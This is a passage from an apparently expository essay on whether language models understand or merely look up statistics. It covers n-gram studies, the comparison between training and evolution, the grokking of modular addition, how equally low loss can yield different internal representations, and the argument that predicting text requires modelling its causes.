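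A defender of the look-up claim could apply it to single columns instead of whole sums. A table for one column needs only 200 entries (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), and any large body of text contains enough examples to fill it. But a system that looks up each column and passes on the carry is doing column addition. If that counts as look-up, so does a child's arithmetic, and the claim is no longer an objection. To be an objection, it has to specify what the model stores and how simple the rule for using it is.

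### Comparing models with n-gram counts

Researchers have made the claim precise using n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. An n-gram model counts like a bigram model, but uses the previous n−1 words instead of one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the practical limit on n at 4 or 5. If a sequence never occurs in the training text, the model can back off, dropping the oldest word and trying again with the shorter sequence. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) formally defines this procedure.

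Look-up works better than one might expect. In *Infini-gram*, Liu and Min (2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens and removed the limit on n-gram length, so their program always uses the longest stretch of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the text. It predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time. Correct continuations of ordinary text are therefore not, by themselves, evidence against look-up.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) reports the most direct test. Nguyen trained transformers on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia, and collected n-gram counts from the same text. He then defined 378 rules for predicting the next token from those counts. Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context, and can keep a token, drop it or treat it as a blank that any token can fill. For example, one rule finds every place in the training text where a full stop is followed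 by any one token and then "loved to", and counts what comes next. For each token in new text, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether both gave the highest probability to the same token.

| Text | Model's top choice is the correct token | Agreement of plain back-off with the model | Agreement of the best of 378 rules with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
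| Children's stories | 69.6% | 56.7% | 78.9% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 43.9% | 67.7% |

Plain back-off is a complete method that a program could run without the model. Its top token differs from the model's 43% of the time on the stories and 56% of the time on Wikipedia, so the models are not simply using back-off. The higher agreement figures are harder to interpret because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer. He says the rules describe the model's predictions without explaining them, since we can't tell in advance which rule will fit.

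With enough rules, matching the model's top choice would mean nothing, because a set with one rule for every token, each always predicting its own token, would match every time. Nguyen recognises this and also compares the full distributions, using a distance that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On the stories, the average distance between the model and the best rule falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. The rules therefore capture part of the model's behaviour, but a sizeable gap remains. Even if a model did work by choosing the right rule out of 378 for each context, stored counts alone wouldn't explain how it chose. Nguyen thinks the best models go well beyond n-gram rules, for example when they write a rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

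In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) took more than 1,400 snapshots during the training of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from three quantities: how common a word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. At a peak early in training, these explained 86–98% of the variance. The share then fell, most of all in the largest models, though even there it stayed at half or more. The largest models were by then also ahead of the smaller ones on standard tests. Together, these results suggest that the largest models had begun to use cues that the three quantities miss.

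Michaelov and colleagues point out that a word that has often followed a certain phrase is likely to follow it again. Any good predictor, including one that understood every word, would therefore give probabilities that correlate with the counts, so the correlation doesn't show that half of what a large model does is look-up. Michaelov and colleagues also cite better evidence from inside the networks, where studies found neurons dedicated to particular n-grams in one family of models and circuits for bigrams in another. Some parts of these networks do perform look-up, but the comparisons give good reason to think that the whole network does more than that.

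A network can also use frequencies without having stored them. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gave transformers text in artificial languages and compared their predictions with those of several simpler methods. The transformers' predictions were closer to those of a 3-gram model that counted only sequences in the prompt (a distance of 0.21) than to the true probabilities in the language (0.36). This is close to a statistical mechanism in the sceptic's sense, except that the network must gather the counts as it reads. Unlike a stored table, such a mechanism could work on material that appears nowhere in the training text.

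### Whether the higher-level description is true

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that models understand, because a higher-level description can be possible for a system without being true of it. A piano's hammers strike strings whether someone plays a harmony or presses keys at random, and we have to listen to find out which. In the same way, a network that multiplies matrices might or might not reason. Marr's levels answer the objection that multiplying matrices rules out understanding, but they provide no evidence that models understand.

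This reply is correct, and Millière and Buckner mostly agree with it. They suggest taking Blockhead as the null hypothesis and looking for evidence that rules it out, much as animal psychologists first try to explain clever behaviour by reflexes and simple conditioning. They think models are more than Blockheads, but they don't think good behaviour is enough to prove it, so they also look to experiments that read and alter a model's internal states.

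Critics can also confuse the levels. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) treats a transformer as a finite-order Markov kernel, a fixed rule that turns each context, up to some maximum length, into probabilities for the next token. It argues that apparent reasoning reflects statistical regularities in this rule rather than explicit logical mechanisms. But Zarechnev's network is also a finite-order Markov kernel, and so is an ordinary computer program that prints a sum one digit at a time. The description is true of all of them at the task level, so it gives no reason to expect statistical regularities inside the model rather than logic. Højer's claim that models offer no guarantee of logical consistency is better supported. The carrying errors that Bie and colleagues found are an example, since a calculator that followed the rule for carrying would follow it every time.

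Showing that a network doesn't look up memorized answers doesn't establish much about understanding either. A network that adds correctly has a procedure that works on new numbers, which is a small case of applying what it represents to new tasks. That procedure doesn't require understanding what a number is, or that sums are useful for counting money.

### Human thought as statistics

Some people reply to the sceptic that human thought is statistical too. Futrell and Mahowald remark in passing that "the brain is also probabilistic". This is easy to believe about people's output, since a person asked to finish the same sentence on different days will sometimes choose different words. But that variation doesn't show that people think by consulting stored frequencies, which is much less obvious.

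If human thought is statistical in some sense, then being statistical in that sense can't prevent understanding, because people understand things. A sceptic would have to name some other difference between people and models, such as having a body or intending to communicate. But this similarity is no reason to think that models understand. A bigram model of restaurant questions is statistical in all four senses, and nobody thinks it understands food.

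## The comparison with evolution

People often respond to the objection that a model "was only trained to predict tokens" by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection also has a simple criterion, and it produced animals that see, fly and do mathematics. The argument has four steps.

1. Natural selection favours inherited traits only to the extent that they lead to more surviving offspring.
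2. Natural selection produced people, who can do mathematics.
3. Therefore a process with a simple criterion can produce complicated capacities.
4. Therefore the simplicity of next-token prediction doesn't show that models trained on it have only simple capacities.

A sceptic who says that models can't reason because training rewarded only prediction assumes that a process which rewards one thing can produce only systems that do that one thing. The argument refutes this general principle with a single counterexample. Step 2 needs some care, since selection never favoured algebra as such. People lived for tens of thousands of years without written mathematics, so what evolution produced was a brain that could learn it. That capacity is still complicated, so the argument holds.

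In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) say that sceptics mistakenly infer how a system achieves its goal from the goal itself. People are partly the product of a process that maximises genetic fitness, yet they track the truth, at least in some domains some of the time. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) makes the same comparison in response to the claim that models only match strings. Even if all organisms do is maximise fitness, the best way to do that turned out to include seeing, flying and having models of the world. Neither work treats the comparison as proof about language models. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a "live hypothesis" that models track the truth, and Chalmers says that whether current models contain world models is an empirical question.

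In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) adds examples from robotics. When researchers selected groups of robots for their ability to forage, the robots also developed a way of communicating, although nobody had rewarded them for communicating. A robot hand trained to solve a Rubik's cube learned to turn and shift objects in its fingers. Nolfi warns that the more indirectly a skill contributes to the task, the less likely a system is to acquire it.

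### Levels of optimisation

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that evolution shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is thinking only about the sum, not about sex or even about how the right answer will lead to good grades, a job and eventually children. A monk can take a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. The criterion that shaped a system may therefore play no part in the system's thoughts.

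Alexander thinks that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are confusing levels of optimisation. He describes a series of processes, each of which builds the next. (Marr's levels, by contrast, are different ways of describing one system.)

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which design models to make a profit |
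| Learning process | The brain predicts what its senses will receive next, and changes to predict better | Training changes the weights to predict the next token better |
| Result of learning | A model of the world, and ordinary thinking | In Alexander's view, much the same |

The table pairs next-token prediction with the brain's own predictions, and evolution with the companies. The popular comparison instead pairs next-token prediction with evolution. Alexander admits that this makes the popular comparison "slightly off", but he thinks it may be the better teaching tool, because many sceptics haven't heard that people are predictors too.

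In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot of built-in knowledge and intelligence. Patel objected that evolution mainly gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself. A genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so people must learn most things after birth, whereas a model's weights store what it learned in training. Quintin Pope adds in his essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that what an animal learns is lost when it dies, unless it can teach others, so evolution can build only on changes to genes. Karpathy partly agreed with Patel, but replied that pretraining also makes a network better at learning from its prompt, which is closer to what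 evolution did for us.

Alexander's corrected version relies on a weaker premise, predictive coding, which is the theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. He says a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", though he calls this an oversimplification. Karpathy (2025), in *The space of minds*, lists the differences between animals and language models and puts question marks in place of the brain's learning algorithm.

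The popular version therefore compares the wrong levels, but it starts from a fact that almost nobody doubts. It still works as a counterexample, because the sceptic's principle was supposed to hold for any simple criterion at any level. Someone who wanted to argue that models probably learn the way people do would need the corrected version, which compares the right levels but starts from a theory that may be false.

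### Changes of function

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, use biology differently. One of their two arguments against the word "just" is that functions can change. On an influential account, a thing's function is what it was designed or selected to do. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company doesn't seem to have changed the formula to make it lubricate better, so on this account its function is still just to displace water.

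A new use gives a thing a new function only if people begin to redesign the thing for that use. In post-training, developers redesign language models for use as chatbots. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that chatbots, like Play-Doh, have gained a new function and are now more than next-token predictors.

This is a good answer to someone who calls a chatbot just a next-token predictor, but it doesn't apply to a base model. It also concerns what a thing is for, which can differ from what it can do. WD-40 loosens a stiff hinge whatever its official function is, and a base model might likewise be able to reason even though its only function was to predict text. WD-40 is therefore the better example when the question is what pretraining can produce.

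### The gene's-eye view

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that the gene's-eye view of evolution leaves too much out of its explanations. This view, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made popular, holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread by getting extra copies into the next generation, even though they disrupt the rest of the genome. Selection on whole genomes then works against them, and a biologist who looks only at competition between genes will miss half of the conflict. Explanations in biology need both what the philosopher David Hull called replicators, such as genes, which pass on copies, and what he called interactors, such as organisms, whose success in the world decides which replicators spread.

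In the comparison, tokens correspond to genes, and sentences and paragraphs correspond to the larger units that genes build. A model produces text one token at a time, but that doesn't explain why the paragraphs make sense. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that doesn't explain why only the first can answer a question about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s.

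That is true, but the obvious explanation is that the two models were trained differently, which a sceptic can accept. The argument shows that "it predicts the next token" is an incomplete explanation of what a model does, but not that understanding is the missing part. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber are cautious about this, and say that a model has learned networks of associations between tokens, with syntactic and "(possibly) semantic" structure.

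### Where training differs from evolution

Evolution refutes the principle that a simple criterion produces only simple capacities, but training a model differs from evolution in several ways, and a sceptic could use each difference to propose a narrower principle. For example, perhaps a simple criterion produces only simple capacities in a learner that can't act. Evolution is not a counterexample to that, because organisms act, but the sceptic would still need a reason to believe it. A difference might also make understanding less likely without ruling it out.

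Organisms face the consequences of their actions. A rabbit that misjudges the distance to its burrow may get caught. In pretraining, a model's predictions don't change the text it receives next. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers this a fundamental flaw. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that language models mimic people, who have models of the world, and so can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also says that the models have no ground truth, but this seems wrong about pretraining, where the actual next token is the ground truth and predicting the report of an experiment can mean predicting its result.

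Sutton is right that a model in pretraining can't test a guess by trying something. It has to rely on writers who tried it, and they won't have tried everything. This makes some kinds of understanding less likely. It would make them impossible only if passive learners could never get beyond imitation, but Zarechnev's small network learned to add new numbers without acting on anything. Sutton could reply, as he says about mathematics in the interview, that calculating is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. The narrower principle might still hold for physical knowledge. Refuting it would take evidence about what models trained on text have learned, which neither evolution nor the addition result provides.

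**Fitness has no fixed ceiling, while loss has a floor.** When foxes get faster, rabbits need to get faster too, so selection can keep favouring improvements in both. Loss can't keep falling, because text isn't fully predictable. If a source begins its texts with "red" 70% of the time and "white" 30% of the time, even a perfect predictor has a mean loss on the first word of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

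and training gives it no reason to change further. Nolfi suggests that models trained on human text can probably acquire only abilities that the writers had, although a model could outperform any one person by combining the skills of many. He contrasts this with evolution, and with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies that people had not known. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton similarly argues that the internet is finite and the world is massively bigger than everything stored on it.

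Nolfi's limit may be too low. Someone who can multiply 89 by 97 can write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but a model that predicts "89" after the equals sign has to find a factor of 8,633, which is harder than multiplying. Even if he is right, a model limited to the level of the people who wrote the text could still understand a great deal, as they did. The floor casts doubt on whether prediction alone could take a model far beyond us. It doesn't rule out ordinary understanding, and makes such understanding less likely only if a model can get close to the floor without it.

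**Gradient descent adjusts one network, while selection acts on populations.** The mathematics is more similar than this suggests. In population genetics, Lande's equation gives the change in the average value of a trait over one generation:

change in average trait = heritable variation × slope of fitness

where the slope is the rise in the logarithm of average fitness for each unit of the trait. If the heritable variation in wing length is 4 mm² and the slope is 0.05 per mm, the average wing grows by 0.2 mm. Gradient descent has the same form, with the learning rate in place of heritable variation and a minus sign because loss should fall. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that under a handful of assumptions evolution approaches gradient descent, and that backpropagation is just a vastly more efficient way to calculate the update. *Direct From Darwin*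 (2026) cites a stricter result by Kucharavy and colleagues, who showed that one class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (the batch-by-batch kind used in training) in the limit.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also see a formal link between reinforcement learning and evolution. In a simple reinforcement learner, successful responses gain weight, much as successful types become more common in a population. This comparison fits the reinforcement learning in post-training better than it fits pretraining. Gradient descent still differs from selection. A population contains many variants at once, while gradient descent follows the slope from a single starting point and might end up with a mediocre method. However, it calculates a slope for every weight at every step, which makes it more precise than selection. It is hard to say whether these differences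 make understanding more or less likely, but there is no obvious reason why they would make it impossible.

**The people who wrote the text already understood things.** A language model is trained on the work of many mathematicians, while evolution had none to copy. This could help or hinder the model. The text contains proofs, explanations and corrected mistakes, from which the model could pick up methods that would take far longer to discover. It also contains finished answers, which the model can imitate without learning the methods. Children also learn mathematics from people who already understand it, so this difference can't make understanding impossible. But it does make good answers weaker evidence of understanding, because a model may have imitated them, as the first people to do arithmetic could not.

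van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, emphasise this difference and reach a sceptical conclusion from the evolutionary comparison itself. They describe training as very fast evolution in an environment made entirely of human text. They think it can produce a good command of grammar, but that the resulting models lack intentionality, the capacity for mental states to be about things. One of their reasons is that models have no purposes beyond their training objective. But organisms have many purposes besides reproduction, because having them helped their ancestors to reproduce. To keep this reason, van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro would have to show that having purposes couldn't help a system to predict text.

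### Most lineages never acquired mathematics

Patel remarked to Sutton that AI systems can solve difficult mathematical problems but almost no animal can. Selection has acted on bacteria for more than three billion years, and no bacterium can do algebra. If evolution were a guide, we would expect a simple criterion to lead to mathematics almost never. Human mathematical ability doesn't change this, because only creatures capable of mathematics would ask the question, and they would find that ability in their own lineage however rare it was.

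But this low rate doesn't carry over to language models, because algebra helps a model predict the next line of a worked solution but doesn't help a bacterium reproduce. On the other hand, Karpathy mentions that animals are under more pressure to be good at everything, since they face many kinds of task and failing at any of them can be fatal. A model can still be used even if it can't count the letters in a word. How likely a model is to acquire an ability depends on how much the ability lowers the loss and how easily training finds it, and we can't learn either from the history of animals.

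The comparison with evolution therefore shows that a simple objective does not imply simple abilities, but it is not evidence of what any particular model can do. For example, it would have applied equally well to Zarechnev's network before and after the network learned to add.

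## Why one training objective can produce different representations

When Zarechnev's network learned to add, its loss fell because its first method got most sums wrong. But two methods can have the same loss, and then the loss doesn't determine which one the network learns.

The loss depends only on output probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities throughout a text have the same loss, regardless of their internal computations. They may still differ on inputs that the text doesn't contain. Even if they agree on every possible input, they may compute their outputs using different representations.

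Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated the difference on new inputs with an artificial language. Each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" or "aaabbb". No string begins with "abaa", so what a model does after "abaa" doesn't affect its loss on the training text or on new text from the same source. A model could still follow half of the pattern, the equal number of each letter, by adding two b's. The transformer they trained made the numbers equal after 43.7% of such prompts. They then trained one model with extra examples that encouraged this and another with examples that discouraged it. All three models had the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on the irregular prompts.

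Almost any kind of problem can appear in ordinary text, but rare ones hardly affect the average loss. Suppose one token in a billion belongs to some unusual kind of problem, and one model's loss on those tokens is 10 higher than another's, a disastrous difference. This raises its mean loss by only 0.00000001.

Networks that give the same output for every input can differ internally because later layers can compensate for differences in earlier ones. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 6 and 1, but for an input of 1, the intermediate value is 2 in the first network and 6 in the second. Networks with more units can differ in many more ways. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution for two-layer networks of this linear kind. They picked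 one in which the internal states for a set of items formed an elephant when plotted. The network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy unrelated to that shape.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain an important exception for language models. If two models give identical probabilities to every token on every input, their final internal states must be related by a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. This requires a condition that language models easily meet. But the result doesn't cover earlier layers, and it doesn't hold when the probabilities are only close. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss on data with one right answer per input and still have final states that no linear transformation relates.

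### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a "clock" with 113 numbers. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

A look-up table with about 3,830 entries and a general method for adding would both fit the training pairs perfectly, so the training loss would not distinguish between them. On the other 8,900 or so pairs, a model using the table would have to guess and would be right about once in 113 tries, while a model using the general method would get them all right.

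The network first memorised the training pairs, within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the final method by examining the weights. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and turns by the angle of the second number from the position of the first. It does this with the trigonometric identity

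cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines, where w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a single circle with neighbouring numbers 1/113 of a turn apart, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, too close to be reliable. The network instead uses five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn apart. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.

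The general method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers between about 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, while training loss and test loss both stayed flat. Test loss dropped only when the network shed the memorised answers. Someone who tested the network at 5,000 epochs would have seen perfect training scores and poor test scores, and could reasonably have concluded that it had only memorised answers, even though the general method was already developing.

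The change depended on weight decay, a procedure that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The networks never generalised without it or some similar pressure. The general method could fit the training pairs with smaller weights, so weight decay favoured it even though the loss on those pairs was close to zero.

### Whether there are two ways to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on a clock with 59 numbers and varied their attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a calculation. Networks with ordinary attention mostly used the method above, called the Clock. Networks whose attention was fixed to treat all tokens equally mostly used a different method, called the Pizza, and both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy.

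The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds which line through the centre of the circle it lies on. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both make 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8, at the other end of the same line, so that line represents 4. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because pairs such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 all have their midpoint at the centre of the clock. Networks get round this by using several circles. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

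Many of the networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and found that the early internal states formed the same disc in both. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that such networks share one abstract algorithm, despite low-level differences. The disagreement is partly about levels of description, since two procedures can share an outline but differ in their steps. Even Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network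 formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc when it received the two numbers side by side rather than added together. The design of a network therefore affects its representations, though perhaps less than Zhong and colleagues thought. Both sides accept the larger difference between memorising sums and calculating them.

Different objectives can also lead to the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to do modular addition with pictures, using the same trigonometric identities.

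### Equal loss on artificial text

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, ran a similar comparison on something closer to language. They trained models to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, but used the same cross-entropy loss. Some of the text came from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal states to identify grammatical categories that shaped the text but did not appear in it.

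| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the representations | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose internal states are the correct probabilities. It predicts perfectly, even on new text, yet the linear classifier did worst on its states. Such a classifier can use only information in a convenient form, so the states might contain more about the grammar than these scores suggest. But the form matters when a system has to use what it learned for another task.

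On the artificial grammar, larger models were also up to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones at almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling. These effects are moderate, and Liu and colleagues found them most clearly in models close to the lowest possible loss, a level they could not reach with real large-scale text. They accept that lower loss generally goes with better performance on other tasks.

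### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same output for every input. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on all positions draws a picture that shows its output for every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical.

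The Picbreeder network uses most of the same components for the left and right sides of the skull, and separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the copy, symmetry appears only at the final layer, and changing any weight produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, in which the network handles a single idea in several disconnected pieces that interfere with one another.

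No test of the two skull networks' outputs could reveal this difference, but it would matter if someone trained them further, for example to draw a new face. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. They report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three tries, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. That is very little evidence, and it comes from a 2020 model. Training a network on one picture also puts less pressure on it to reuse its parts than training it to predict text on every subject. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces such disorder.

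### What selects a solution

If several solutions have equally low loss, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. This bias is the learner's tendency to extend the same data in some ways and not others. Much of it comes from the network's design, including the attention setting that Zhong and colleagues varied.

The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights, also affects which solution training reaches. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared stochastic gradient descent with quasi-Newton methods, which also estimate how the slopes themselves change. With extensive fitting to the training data, the quasi-Newton methods reached deeper minima of the loss, but their solutions did less well on test data. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*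 (2025) argues that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for their speed.

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for one such bias. Even at the lowest possible loss, each batch of text pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so they keep moving. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this movement carries a model towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. On their measure of sharpness, the normally trained model scored 8.0 and the deliberately spoiled one 19.3. They also proved that, for a language of matching brackets, the flattest solution counts the brackets instead of memorising sentences.

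Another bias is towards small weights. In the two-weight network that multiplies by 6, the squares of the weights add up to 13 for weights of 2 and 3, and to 37 for 6 and 1. The smallest possible sum is 12, when both weights are √6, so weight decay would push the network towards those weights. Braun and colleagues showed that in their larger networks, too, minimising the weights leaves only one pattern of similarities between the internal states, which is determined by the training data. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also narrows the options, but requiring it to do well on new inputs does not.

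The amount and variety of data can change which solution is simplest. A table needs another entry for each new pair, whereas the trigonometric method stays the same size. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough pairs, training loss and test loss fell together. A preference for simplicity therefore helps most when the data is too varied for simple shortcuts to fit.

### Evidence that models converge

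If these biases are strong, separately trained networks might end up with similar representations even though the loss doesn't require it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks trained with different objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, and a bias towards simplicity leads them to similar solutions.

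Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which succeeded at more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten pictures closest to it in the vision model's representations and the ten captions closest to its own in the language model's, then counted how many of these pictures and captions belonged together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more matches it had with the vision models, even though most of the vision models had no training on language and the language models had none on images.

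The overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated representations would be expected to overlap by 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The models therefore agree far more than chance would predict, but their representations are still far from identical.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity are misleading. Wider networks can score higher even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper networks can score higher because there are more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions to see how high the scores went by chance, and counted only the excess. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell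 from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the signs of overall convergence, so whether models converge overall is still an open question.

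Similarity can also come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, reports a similarity of 0.864 for networks with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones. This is a good reason for caution in comparing language models with one another. It is a weaker objection to the match between text and images, because random weights would not explain why that match improves as language models get better at prediction.

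*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models overwhelming but finds no consensus on what they are converging towards. Some convergence seems very likely, at least in which things models treat as similar. The training loss could still allow many different representations, because other pressures may narrow the options. Convergence makes it less likely that a model's representations are an accident of its random starting weights. But networks could converge on the same shortcut, or on a common mistake in their training data, so agreement between them doesn't show that they are right about the world.

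### Two arguments that fail

Nanda's network shows that training on prediction can produce more than surface patterns, contrary to the sceptic's claim. The network was trained only to assign a high probability to the right answer, and it learned a method that worked on thousands of pairs that were not in its training data.

Good prediction also does not establish that a model has a world model. At 1,400 epochs, the same network predicted its training pairs almost perfectly from memorised answers. Good prediction on new text is harder to achieve by shallow means, and the memorising network did poorly on the test pairs. But Reizinger's three models had the same loss on new text and still followed different rules, so even good prediction on new text does not determine which rules a model has learned.

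Some representations are more likely than others. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 37 tokens for every weight. At 16 bits per weight, it has less than half a bit of storage per token, which is too little to hold its training text word for word. It must have learned something more compact, but that could be a model of what the text describes or a very large collection of rules of thumb.

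## The argument that predicting text requires modelling its causes

In the interview *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever asked NVIDIA's founder, Jensen Huang, to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer. Sutskever said a reader has to understand the story to predict that name well. He thinks the same is true of text in general, which he described as "a projection of the world", so a network that predicts it accurately must learn something about the process that produced it. When he gave a similar argument to Patel that month, he anticipated the objection that this is only statistics: "Like it is statistics but what is statistics?" People's thoughts and feelings produce the statistics of what they write, so he expects a good predictor to learn about thoughts and feelings.

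Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes a more cautious version of the argument and tests it on an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors disagree. One group of authors believes one set of statements, a second believes another, and a third believes both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, with no label for the author's group. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict how they continue. A linear classifier could then identify the author's group from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first group, it produced that group's statements 89% of the time. The network could therefore infer the author's group from the text, even though it did not represent one consistent set of facts.

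The general argument has four premises.

1. The best possible predictor of a text has to use information about the text's latent causes, which are features of the process that produced it and are not written in it.
2. Trained models come close enough to the best predictor to use this information too.
3. A model that uses information about the causes of a text represents those causes.
4. Representing the causes of a text is a form of understanding it.

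### Two writers

We can prove the claim about the best predictor in a small case. Two people write strings of the letters "a" and "b". The first writes "a" with probability 0.9 at every position, and the second with probability 0.1. We toss a coin to choose who writes each text and don't label the text with the writer's name, so the writer is a latent cause.

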